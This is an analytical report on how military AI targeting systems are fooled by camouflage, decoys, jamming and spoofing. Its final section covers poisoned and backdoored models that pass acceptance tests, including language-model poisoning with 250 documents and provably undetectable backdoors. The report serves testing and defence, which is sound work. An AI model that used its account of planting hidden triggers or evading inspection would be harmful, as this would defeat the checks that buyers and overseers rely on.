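A success rate averaged over many views may not show which views a pattern works from. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, photographed seven real scenes, each with an object such as a stop sign or a laptop, and built a three-dimensional computer model of each. They designed a pattern for one chosen view of the object, fixed a printed copy to the real object, and photographed it from many positions. They made two predictions for each photograph. One used the usual method, which pastes a flat, suitably distorted copy of the pattern into the picture. The other used their own method, which attaches the pattern to the object's surface in the model and renders the scene from the camera's position.

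| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in real photographs | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by scene model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| all | all | 45% | 52% | 46% |

On average, the pasting method overestimated the pattern's success rate by only about six percentage points. Close up and at a steep angle, it predicted success in 60% of pictures, but the real pattern almost never worked. At longer distances it underestimated success, which partly offset this error in the average. The scene model was far more accurate near the object, but beyond three metres it made the defender's prospects look much worse than they were, so Yuan and Zhang relied on it only at short and medium range. Drones usually view objects from much further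 away.

The researchers used this method to examine 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. The patterns worked mostly near the camera view they were designed for, and success declined as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes the decline was uneven, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Larger patterns worked better but failed at the same steep angles and long distances.

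A camouflage pattern may work well against a drone that circles overhead and hardly at all against one that comes in low, so the failure rate q under that camouflage depends on how often each happens. To estimate q, testers have to sample the views that the drone will have in use. Random sampling works here as it does for any fixed attack, provided the testers know the flight paths.

#### From single pictures to whole encounters

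Nearly all of these experiments count pictures, but a drone takes many pictures of the same vehicle as it approaches. Suppose a camouflage hides a vehicle in 70% of pictures and the drone takes ten. If the pictures were independent and the drone reported a vehicle as soon as one picture showed it, the vehicle would stay hidden with a probability of

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

If the drone instead had to detect the vehicle in at least six of the ten pictures, the camouflage would succeed about 95% of the time. Successive pictures are not independent, so the true figures would be closer together, but the software's rule for combining pictures can matter as much as the paint. The strict rule does keep a single misread tractor from triggering a report. A buyer therefore cannot use a research paper's success rate per picture as q in the formula for the fielded failure rate.

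### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud and smoke. People find the pictures hard to read, so users rely more on software to interpret them, and an enemy trying to fool that software has less need to make its changes inconspicuous.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an enemy who sets out metal corner reflectors, which send a strong echo back to the radar, on and around a vehicle. Earlier simulations assumed that the enemy knows the direction from which the radar will look, but this one searched for an arrangement that works from many directions. They added the calculated echoes to real radar pictures of ten vehicle types, which US defence agencies collected in the 1990s. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the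 model, the simulated enemy made it give a wrong answer in 69.1% of cases.

That figure counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. This includes mistaking a T-72 tank for a T-62, although a system that only has to tell military vehicles from others would still be right. The simulated enemy also knows the radar's technical specifications. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet published a physical demonstration of such an attack on a SAR system. The evidence for radar is less developed than the evidence for cameras, where researchers have at least filmed printed patterns.

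This applies to attacks that exploit a learned model. Using reflectors to make a small object look large on radar is an old, proven technique, and Russia does this with its decoy drones.

### What armies have tried

#### Tyres on bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation at a public discussion, which the defence news site The War Zone covered in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Moore said that when a plane has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising it from above.

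Moore is a well-placed source, and the remark supports the view that tyres can cause misses. But Moore named no model and gave no miss rate, so the remark does not show how often they do. The headline also goes further than the quoted remark, which was about computer vision in general. The War Zone had already argued that the tyres were a defence against missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored ones, such as the Storm Shadow cruise missile. It took Moore's words as confirmation. Nobody has published evidence that a missile or drone missed a bomber because of tyres.

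The Russians also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, a cheap attempt to cause false alarms. Fooling more advanced sensors may require better fakes. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, and that decoys had to imitate a real aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it.

#### Striped trucks and dummy soldiers

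*Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, June 2026) describes Russian military vehicles painted with bold stripes like those on ships in the First World War. Navies used these "dazzle" patterns to make a ship's course and speed hard for a submarine's crew to judge, not to hide the ship. The article says the new stripes could hide a truck from Ukrainian drones, though AI experts expect any vivid pattern to stop working before long. This is good evidence that Russian units think the paint is worth trying, but not that it raises the miss rate. The stripes also make a truck easier for a human to spot, which is a drawback because a human operator still makes the final decision on the target in the Ukrainian systems described earlier.

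The evidence on dummy soldiers is thinner. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russia had placed mannequins in trenches. According to the headline, the target is Ukrainian drones, but according to the summary beneath it, Russian AI systems could mistake a mannequin for a soldier. Either way, the claim is about what could happen. A mannequin in uniform may well cause false alarms in a detector trained on pictures of soldiers, but it may fool a human watching the video just as easily, and a thermal camera may expose it unless someone heats it.

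#### Decoy drones

The best-documented case is Russia's use of unarmed decoy drones, which it has mixed into its attacks on Ukraine since 2024 (Maurin, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar echo to resemble that of an armed Shahed drone. Maurin cites media reports that decoys have made up half of the drones in these attacks. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

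If a defender cannot tell decoys from real targets and fires at everything, half of its missiles go to decoys. Ukraine has developed cheaper interceptors, including the $2,500 Sting drone, and a false alarm that uses one of these wastes much less money. The same false-alarm rate in a classifier can therefore be ruinously expensive in one air defence system and acceptable in another.

Physical decoys are well established, but their effect on machine classifiers is not. A decoy may fool a radar operator but not a model, or the reverse. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine, founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He acknowledges that this gives him a commercial interest in the idea that deception works against automated systems. At the front, he saw Russian soldiers come out of a bunker after he made a fake radio call, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal,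 not an observed result". He also expects a model trained on confirmed examples of a decoy to learn to label it as a decoy.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The clearest story of a crude method beating a model comes from a US exercise. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, recounts it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), as told to him by Phil Root, an official at the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers spent six days improving a system for detecting people while a squad of Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it undetected.

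All eight Marines avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise walking people, which none of these Marines resembled.

If the eight approaches counted as independent trials, the formula for the zero-failure test would put the Marines' success rate above 69% with 95% confidence, since 0.69 to the power of eight is about 0.05. But two of the Marines shared a box, so their approaches were not independent, and the published story relies on two people's memories rather than a test report. It also covers only one early system, and a modern detector might well notice a somersaulting Marine.

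The episode still shows something about how people search for ways to fool a system. The Marines had no access to the model's internals, no computer and no chance to practise against the finished system. But they had spent six days watching what the engineers showed it, so they could guess what it had never seen. That guess saved them from searching through millions of possible patterns. Of the freedoms that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish, the Marines had the freedom to present anything that still let them reach the traffic circle. They did not have to get past a human guard, who would have noticed a person with a box over their head.

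### How seriously to take the laboratory attacks

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that the laboratory results predict battlefield performance. The pattern designers usually had full access to the model and could test thousands of versions against it. Several teams attacked years-old detectors and filmed a few cooperative subjects at short range. No published study gives the miss rate of a fielded military system against a patterned vehicle in combat. DARPA's SABER programme, which builds red teams to attack military AI under realistic conditions, is one attempt to fill this gap.

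However, the assumption that an enemy has full access to the model is sometimes realistic. Drones crash, and an enemy that recovers one intact may also recover its model.

Crude changes avoid the sceptics' main objection because they require neither access to the model nor control over the picture. How well they work seems to depend on the setting. Woo and Lee used a random pattern, not optimised to fool the detector, as a control. Pasted digitally onto car roofs, it cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 20, while the optimised pattern cut it to 6. Covering the roof with something unusual therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the loss from the optimised pattern. Woo and Lee nevertheless credit the optimised patterns with most of the effect. That fits their confidence scores better, since the random pattern lowered those by 29% and the optimised one by 73%.

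Random patterns did little to hide people seen from the ground. In Bagley and colleagues' digital tests, one lowered average precision only from 100 to 92, and in Zhang and colleagues' simulation a detector still scored 89 on people in randomly patterned clothes. A likely reason for the difference is that covering a car's roof hides most of what an overhead camera sees of it, whereas a patterned shirt leaves a person's head, arms and legs visible. If that is right, tarpaulins and tyres are more likely to fool a weapon that looks straight down than one that sees its target from the side.

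For an acceptance decision, the crude methods deserve attention first. Any enemy can use them, and a buyer can test them cheaply because they do not adapt to the model. For one trick, such as branches on the turret, the zero-failure test again needs 29 independent encounters to put a 10% bound on its success rate. If the testers have a list of 20 tricks and want all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, they can allow each test a risk of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. Each trick then needs

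ln(0.0025) / ln(0.9) ≈ 56.9

or 57 encounters, and the whole list needs 1,140. That is affordable for a weapon that an army will buy by the thousand. The weak point is the list itself, since the engineers at the traffic circle would have had to think of the fir tree.

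## Jamming and spoofing of sensors and navigation

Jamming and spoofing interfere with the signals that reach navigation receivers, radars and cameras. Camouflage and decoys instead change what a sensor looks at. A navigation error can lead to a wrong attack even if nobody has tampered with the images.

Suppose the drone in the running example has to attack a vehicle at known coordinates. A satellite receiver works out the drone's position, and the software uses that position to choose a patch of ground to search. The model classifies the objects there, and the drone attacks what the model reports as a military vehicle. If the position is accurate to 30 metres, the patch may contain only one civilian vehicle. If jamming raises the error to 300 metres, the drone has to search a circle with a hundred times the area and perhaps a hundred civilian vehicles. If errors are independent, a model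 with a false-alarm rate of 1% will report at least one of them as military with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The model is exactly as good as it was in the acceptance test, but the chance of a false alarm on this flight has risen from 1% to 63%.

A sensor error does not always make a weapon fail, so the failure rate of one sensor cannot be taken as the failure rate of the weapon. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, traces each attack from the sensor to the car's movement. In one case, false laser pulses hide a real object from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. This causes a collision only if the attacker keeps up the interference and the car's software gives the lidar more weight than its other sensors.

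### Why satellite navigation is easy to drown out

Each satellite of the American GPS system broadcasts a known code, and a receiver measures how long the code took to arrive. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, so

measured distance = true distance + c × clock error

where c is the speed of light. The receiver has to find three coordinates and the clock error, which takes signals from at least four satellites.

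*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that navigation satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres away and that their signals reach the ground weaker than thermal noise. A receiver can still find a signal because it has a copy of the signal's code. It compares the incoming mixture with that copy and adds up the result over many samples, so that the signal accumulates while the noise largely cancels out. If a jammer adds enough noise, the receiver can no longer find the signal.

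RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from a British defence institute, puts the strength of a GPS signal at the ground at about −127 dBm. This scale counts decibels above or below one milliwatt, and each 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Russia's Zhitel jammer reportedly transmits 10 kilowatts, which is +70 dBm. (The commentary prints −70, but its later figures only make sense with a plus sign.) Over 30 kilometres, the jamming signal loses up to 126 decibels, which leaves

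70 − 126 = −56 dBm

The jamming signal that reaches the weapon is 71 decibels above the satellite signal, or about 13 million times as strong. This calculation assumes a clear line of sight, which hills often block for a low-flying drone but seldom for a bomb falling from high altitude. The jammer's advantage grows as the weapon approaches, because the received power rises a hundredfold when the distance falls to a tenth.

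RUSI points out that a powerful jamming transmitter is easy to locate and shell, and that it can disrupt its own side's troops. Both risks limit how often an enemy can use jamming.

### False signals and the checks against them

A jammed receiver usually stops giving a position, so the weapon can switch to another way of navigating, but a spoofed receiver may give no sign that anything is wrong. If a false signal arrives a ten-millionth of a second later than the real one would have, it adds 30 metres to the measured distance.

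*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several outcomes of spoofing. A false signal that is too weak only adds noise. If the receiver picks up false signals for some satellites and real ones for others, the measured distances are generally inconsistent, and the receiver may report an inaccurate position or none at all. If all the signals are false, the distances can be perfectly consistent with a wrong position.

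| Check | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality against total power | A signal that is too clear for the amount of noise | A spoofer can adjust its power and add noise |
| Comparison with motion sensors | A jump in position without any matching movement | Motion sensors drift, so a slow deception may pass |
| Several antennas | Signals that all come from one direction | The enemy can transmit from several places |
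| Encryption | Signals without the secret code | The enemy can rebroadcast real signals or simply jam |
| Accurate clock | A sudden shift in time | Not every receiver has one |

Noticing interference is easier than identifying it. Kriezis and colleagues took receivers costing less than $400 each to Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where organisers transmit jamming and spoofing signals on a known schedule. Under jamming, signal quality falls by about one decibel for each decibel of added noise. If the quality stayed clearly above the level expected from jamming, the software labelled the interference as spoofing. The researchers had set the thresholds in California, aiming for about one false alarm every 12 days.

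In Norway the receivers detected interference more than 99% of the time. They labelled spoofing correctly only 53% to 67% of the time with a geostationary satellite, whose signal is unusually steady, and almost never with ordinary GPS satellites. This was partly because some of the spoofing failed. In two of the seven spoofing runs, the receiver that the researchers examined most closely did not pick up the false signals.

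A weapon may not need to label the interference correctly, since it should stop using the satellite position in either case. But these receivers stood still under an open sky and could calibrate themselves on undisturbed signals. Kriezis and colleagues recommend doing this for at least half an hour, which a bomb in flight cannot do. An alarm also does not give the weapon its position, and *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) notes that most checks on the signal itself cannot supply an alternative one.

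### Guided bombs in Ukraine

The best-known case is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. According to RUSI, it hits within 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres with only its inertial system, which tracks the bomb's movements.

Ukraine began using the kits in February 2023. The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported in May 2024 that success rates had dropped within weeks and that bombs were missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. The manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May 2023, Russia stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached a low in July. Overall it was above 60% for much of the year. (The same assessments describe a much steeper fall for the GPS-guided Excalibur shell.)

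A bomb that has lost GPS and fallen back on its inertial system would be expected to miss by a distance like 20 metres. A miss of 1.2 kilometres is forty times the system's stated error, so something else must also have gone wrong. The bomb may have started with a wrong position, received a false signal or had a mechanical fault, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

Experts who saw the classified evidence disagreed about whether jamming caused the misses. Business Insider's *Russian jamming may have hamstrung a US-made bomb kit* describes a leaked Pentagon document, which says that Ukraine had dropped at least nine of the bombs by early 2023 and that four appeared to have missed because of jamming. But the same document quotes the director of the Pentagon's Joint Navigation Warfare Center, who compared the targets with the positions of active jammers and concluded that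 jamming should not have affected these strikes. The sample is also too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the drops were independent, four misses in nine give a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 79%.

The assessments give a hit rate of nearly 90% for another American weapon, the GBU-39 small-diameter bomb. This does not prove that it resists jamming better than the JDAM, because Ukraine received it only in November 2023 and may have used it against different targets. The documents attribute its success to its small surface, which makes it harder to detect and intercept but has little to do with navigation. Ukraine still wants JDAMs, and Janes reports that in May 2026 the United States approved the sale of another 1,532 kits.

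#### Russian bombs and better antennas

Russia's guided bombs seem to have become more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming. Drozdova (2026), in *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів*, compared bomb craters in satellite pictures of two heavily attacked stretches of the front. Russian crews often bomb whole strips of woodland where Ukrainian soldiers might be hiding, so a crater in an open field is probably a miss.

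The figures appear in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). In June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside the fields, a ratio of 1.3 to the about 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On the other stretch, between May and July 2026, the ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5.

The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the same aim can produce different ratios in different places. In the 2025 area, the ratio could not have exceeded 704/218, or 3.2, even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where a smaller share of the land lies outside the fields. The researchers also did not know the intended targets. Still, 1.3 is so far below the maximum of 3.2 that an improvement is the most likely explanation.

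The study credits larger antenna arrays, which can become less sensitive toward a jammer while still receiving satellite signals from other directions. In principle, an array with n elements can suppress noise from up to n − 1 directions. Russia increased the number of elements in its bombs' arrays from four to eight by March 2024 and to twelve by April 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says versions with sixteen are now in mass production. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, perhaps because Ukraine was adapting its jamming.

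### What a learned model adds

Many systems combine several sensors so that data from one can reveal an error in another. A simple rule might report an object only if the camera and the lidar both detect it. A fusion model instead learns from examples how to combine the data. If none of those examples contain spoofed data, agreement between the sensors is always a good sign in training that an object is real, and the model sees no examples that would teach it otherwise.

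In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested what happens when a camera and a lidar receive matching false data. They added a false car to 200 recorded street scenes and a false pedestrian to another 200, each 20 to 40 metres ahead. Each false object was a patch in the camera image and a cluster of lidar points in the same place. The attack counted as successful if the model reported the intended kind of object there with a confidence above 50%. It succeeded with 176 of the 200 cars and 166 of the 200 pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

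This figure assumes that the enemy has already deceived both sensors. Khan and Hasan edited the recordings and did not build devices to produce such data in the street. A real attacker would have to align two false signals in space, and in time to within tens of milliseconds, while the vehicle was moving. If that worked half the time, the overall success rate would be about 43%. The added objects came from real scenes, so a good detector ought to find them. The experiment shows that the model has no effective defence against realistic false data, which is a different weakness from misreading an odd pattern.

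Researchers have deceived single sensors in physical experiments. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fired laser pulses at a real lidar while a motorised mount kept the beam on it. The attack succeeded almost every time against three programs that work out a vehicle's position from lidar scans. Because these programs do not classify objects, the result is more relevant to navigation than to target recognition. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes an experiment in which false radar signals made a Tesla Model S detect obstacles that did not exist or ignore real ones. Some attacks need no transmitter. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used ordinary mirrors to add objects to a lidar's view or remove them.

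#### Attacks through the waveform

Learned models also classify radio and radar signals, for instance to recognise what kind of jamming a radar is facing. As with images, an enemy who can aim a disturbance straight at the nearest error can cause it with much less power than random noise would need. For a classifier that reads 128 samples of a signal with two values each, or 256 coordinates, the aimed disturbance needs 1/256 of the power (24 decibels less) if the boundary between classes is flat. In 2018, Meysam Sadeghi and Erik Larsson found that signals designed this way harmed a radio classifier much more than ordinary jamming did.

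The saving is smaller in practice because the enemy usually cannot match the timing of the signal it wants to alter. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) studied disturbances that are more practical because they do not depend on the particular signal. Radar is harder to attack this way. According to *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), the change has to survive the radar receiver's processing, and it was difficult to keep inconspicuous there with earlier methods.

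Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues also tested a defence that lets the classifier reject suspicious signals. Under attack, the classifier was significantly more accurate with this defence than without it. For a weapon, a rejection may mean a failed mission, but it is much less dangerous than a false alarm. A test report should therefore count rejections separately from misses and correct answers.

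### A curve instead of a single success rate

Suppose a weapon hits its target in 95% of trials with clean signals, 70% under moderate jamming and 10% under high jamming. If the tester runs shares w₁, w₂ and w₃ of the trials under these conditions, the average success rate is

95% × w₁ + 70% × w₂ + 10% × w₃

The table compares this weapon, A, with an invented competitor, B, that scores 80%, 75% and 60%.

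| Share of trials: clean / moderate / high | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| one third each | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 36.5% | 66.5% |

Weapon A's average can be anywhere from 10% to 95%, depending on a choice the tester makes before the first trial. That choice also determines which weapon has the higher average. More trials would make each average more precise but no more relevant to the war the buyer expects. The JDAM's hit rate of "more than 60%" has the same problem, because it combines results from months with different levels of jamming and from two versions of the kit.

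If the tester reports the three results separately, the buyer can weight them differently when intelligence about the enemy changes. A curve of reliability against jamming should show, on its horizontal axis, the jamming power that reaches the weapon relative to the satellite signal. The transmitter's power is less useful because a weak jammer nearby can do as much harm as a strong one far away.

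Three points are also too few. A receiver can often tolerate increasing noise until it suddenly loses the signal, so the success rate may stay near 70% as jamming power rises and then collapse, which a straight line between 70% and 10% would hide. The tester should therefore run most of the trials around the power at which performance starts to drop. The number and position of the jammers also matter, since an antenna array that suppresses one jammer may fail against several.

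Spoofing attacks differ in more than power, so the results need a separate entry for each type. Argo and colleagues describe two smartphone studies by the same team that show how much the type can matter. In the first, which tested three phones, the false signals mostly either blocked the satellite position or had no effect. In the second, the team tested 18 phones, jammed the real signals first, and set the false position 12 kilometres away instead of 144. These phones were much more likely to report the false position. Because both the phones and the method changed, it is unclear which change made the difference, but a buyer who had seen only the first result would have thought smartphones fairly safe from spoofing.

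### Cameras as an answer to jamming

A weapon that does not need satellites or a radio link gives a jammer much less to attack. A drone with visual navigation finds its position by comparing the ground below it with stored pictures or maps, and onboard target recognition then guides it over the last stretch. Other sensors can also reduce a weapon's dependence on satellites. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that the Storm Shadow missile is less susceptible to jamming because it also matches the terrain along its route with an internal map. *Jamming doesn't stop Russia hitting bridges* (Vivdych, 2026) cites an expert who attributes the accuracy of Russia's Iskander missile to a radar scan just before impact. *Ukraine finds Russia's Geran drones fitted with a compass* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia has also begun fitting magnetometers to its Geran attack drones. These act as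 compasses, so they give a direction but not a position.

These methods make the enemy's task harder, because one jammer can affect every satellite receiver for miles around, while a camouflage net hides only one vehicle. But they also make the drone depend more heavily on its classifier, and the enemy can gain more by attacking the camera.

A Russian attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 damaged apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy, and killed nine people. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had blocked the Russian drones' GPS and radio control, so they were choosing targets with their onboard systems and striking more or less anywhere, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). He inferred this from the pattern of strikes, and the report mentions no examination of the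 drones' software. If he is right, jamming disrupted the attackers' plan but did not protect the city.

Jamming and camouflage can also do more damage together than their separate results suggest. Suppose a drone with visual navigation has these invented success rates:

| | No camouflage | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 90% | 75% |
| Jamming | 85% | 30% |

Without jamming, a human operator watching the video spots many of the camouflaged vehicles that the model misses. Jamming cuts the video link, so no one corrects the model's misses. A tester who tried camouflage and jamming separately would never see a success rate below 75%. DARPA's SABER programme allows for such combinations. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team will have to consider effects on multiple sensors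 and may use electronic warfare to reach a system's AI components.

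## Poisoned and backdoored models that pass acceptance tests

An enemy can use camouflage and jamming against a weapon already in service, and can also tamper with the model before the buyer tests it. Whether the acceptance test detects this depends on what the tampering does.

Crude poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, changed the labels of 100 of the 500 training examples for a product-inspection model, choosing groups of similar examples. The model's accuracy on new data fell to about 60%, but a check that reused the training data still showed about 90%. A buyer with a separate, correctly labelled test set would have seen the drop.

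A backdoor does not affect the test score if the test never triggers it. Suppose a drone's model finds 99% of ordinary tanks but never reports a tank with a certain painted mark. The test images show no marked tanks, so the model passes. DARPA's SABER programme gives a similar example, in which poisoned data do not reduce performance on the test range.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to plant a backdoor in a model. Attackers can add bad examples to the training data, change the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alter its architecture, for instance by inserting a malicious component. A supplier who trains the model for the buyer can do all three.

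In the case of poisoned data, some training pictures show marked tanks with the label "no military vehicle". The model therefore learns to treat the mark as strong evidence against a military vehicle. In simplified form, its score for a picture is then

score = ordinary evidence − B × m

where B is a large number and m is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is not. Without the mark the last term is zero, and the model behaves as it would have done anyway.

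Real networks do not separate the two terms as cleanly, but the side effects of poisoning can be very small. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the exact behaviour of a very small network trained on poisoned data. The change in its accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of the share of training examples that are poisoned, so poisoning a tenth as many examples makes the change about a hundred times smaller.

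Editing the weights directly can be just as precise. Irad Zehavi and Adi Shamir altered a face-recognition network so that it misidentified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time, while its overall accuracy was 99.35%, according to Kegelmeyer's 2023 conference slides. The trigger is a person rather than a mark. The military counterpart would be a model that fails on a single type of vehicle. A buyer could expose that failure by testing each type separately, but only because the buyer can list the types.

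### Why more random images barely help

Let t be the probability that a random natural image contains the trigger. The probability that at least one of n test images contains it is

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

| Share of natural images with the trigger (t) | 299 images | 2,995 images | 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9% | 26% | nearly 100% |
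| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

The enemy designs the trigger and so controls t, the chance that a random test image contains it. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of 20 squares, each black or white, and each square matches by chance half the time. Then t is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Adding ten squares takes only a little more paint but reduces t to about one in a billion, and the tester would then need 3.2 billion random images for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the trigger never occurs naturally, t is zero and no random sample will include it, however large.

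An enemy that has planted a backdoor already knows which mark will make the model fail, whereas the enemy in the earlier example had to search for the right stripes. In the formula for the fielded failure rate, q may be close to 100% for marked vehicles, and the enemy can keep a, the share of encounters in which it uses the mark, at zero until an important battle. Months of good service before that battle are therefore no better evidence of how the model will handle marked vehicles than the acceptance test was. If a marked tank does appear in a test that allows a few failures, the model's failure to detect it will look like any other miss.

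### How little poisoned data is enough

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first demonstration of a backdoor in an image classifier. It showed that an outside trainer could deliver a network that had state-of-the-art accuracy on the customer's own validation samples but misbehaved on inputs the trainer had chosen. The experiments started with handwritten digits and moved on to traffic signs, where a simple visual trigger made the network misread a stop sign. Reese and colleagues add that the backdoor could survive retraining for another task.

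*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that poisoning a language model takes roughly the same number of documents however large the training dataset is. Researchers had assumed for years that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make very large datasets hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

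The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

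The number 250 does not apply to image classifiers, because they train on different data, often many times over, and this study did not test whether poisoning could hide a tank. The result is still a reason to distrust percentages when judging the risk of poisoning. If 250 pictures were enough to poison Ukraine's set of 5 million labelled frames, they would make up 0.005% of it, and a reviewer who checked 1,000 random frames would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. Reese and colleagues cite a successful attack with 0.005% of the data poisoned, though they do not say on what kind of model.

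Seddik and Seddik provide more direct evidence on images. They trained networks on three standard sets of small pictures and measured how strong the trigger had to be for a given poisoned share. Their theory predicts the following for an attacker who wants to poison a hundredth as many examples:

- If the network's internal features stay fixed during training, the trigger has to be ten times as strong.
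- If the network learns its own features, as modern ones do, the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong.

In the experiments, too, a weaker trigger was enough for the networks that learned features, whatever share of the data was poisoned. Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the language-model result. The match is only approximate because, for a trigger of fixed strength, their formula still requires a fixed share of the data, not a fixed number of examples. But a crew that paints on the trigger can often make it stronger.

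*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor some simple models and a common type of neural network. The attacker has to know general facts, such as the size of the training set and the range of the data, but not the individual examples. The proof shows that such an attack is mathematically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry it out against a model trained on millions of battlefield pictures.

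### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A buyer may be unable to find the trigger even with a cleverer test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test, if certain assumptions from cryptography hold. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

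One proof shows that a supplier can give any model a backdoor that efficient testers cannot detect if they can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that checks part of each input for a valid signature and overrides the model's answer when it finds one. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who sees a few triggered inputs still cannot make new ones. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who can open up the model may well notice the extra component, because the construction does not hide it.

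In the other result, the tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and a second version assumes the same of a statistical problem. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, whereas image classifiers in practical use have many layers and train all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training. The backdoor also has a practical flaw for the attacker, because the trigger is the same change to every input and anyone who sees it once can copy it.

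Both results assume that the attacker controls the exact numbers that reach the model, which paint on a tank does not allow. Error-correcting codes can help the signature trigger tolerate some noise, but nobody has shown such a trigger working on a vehicle. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect an enemy to hide tanks this way, but they are strong evidence against any supplier's claim that an inspection method can find every backdoor.

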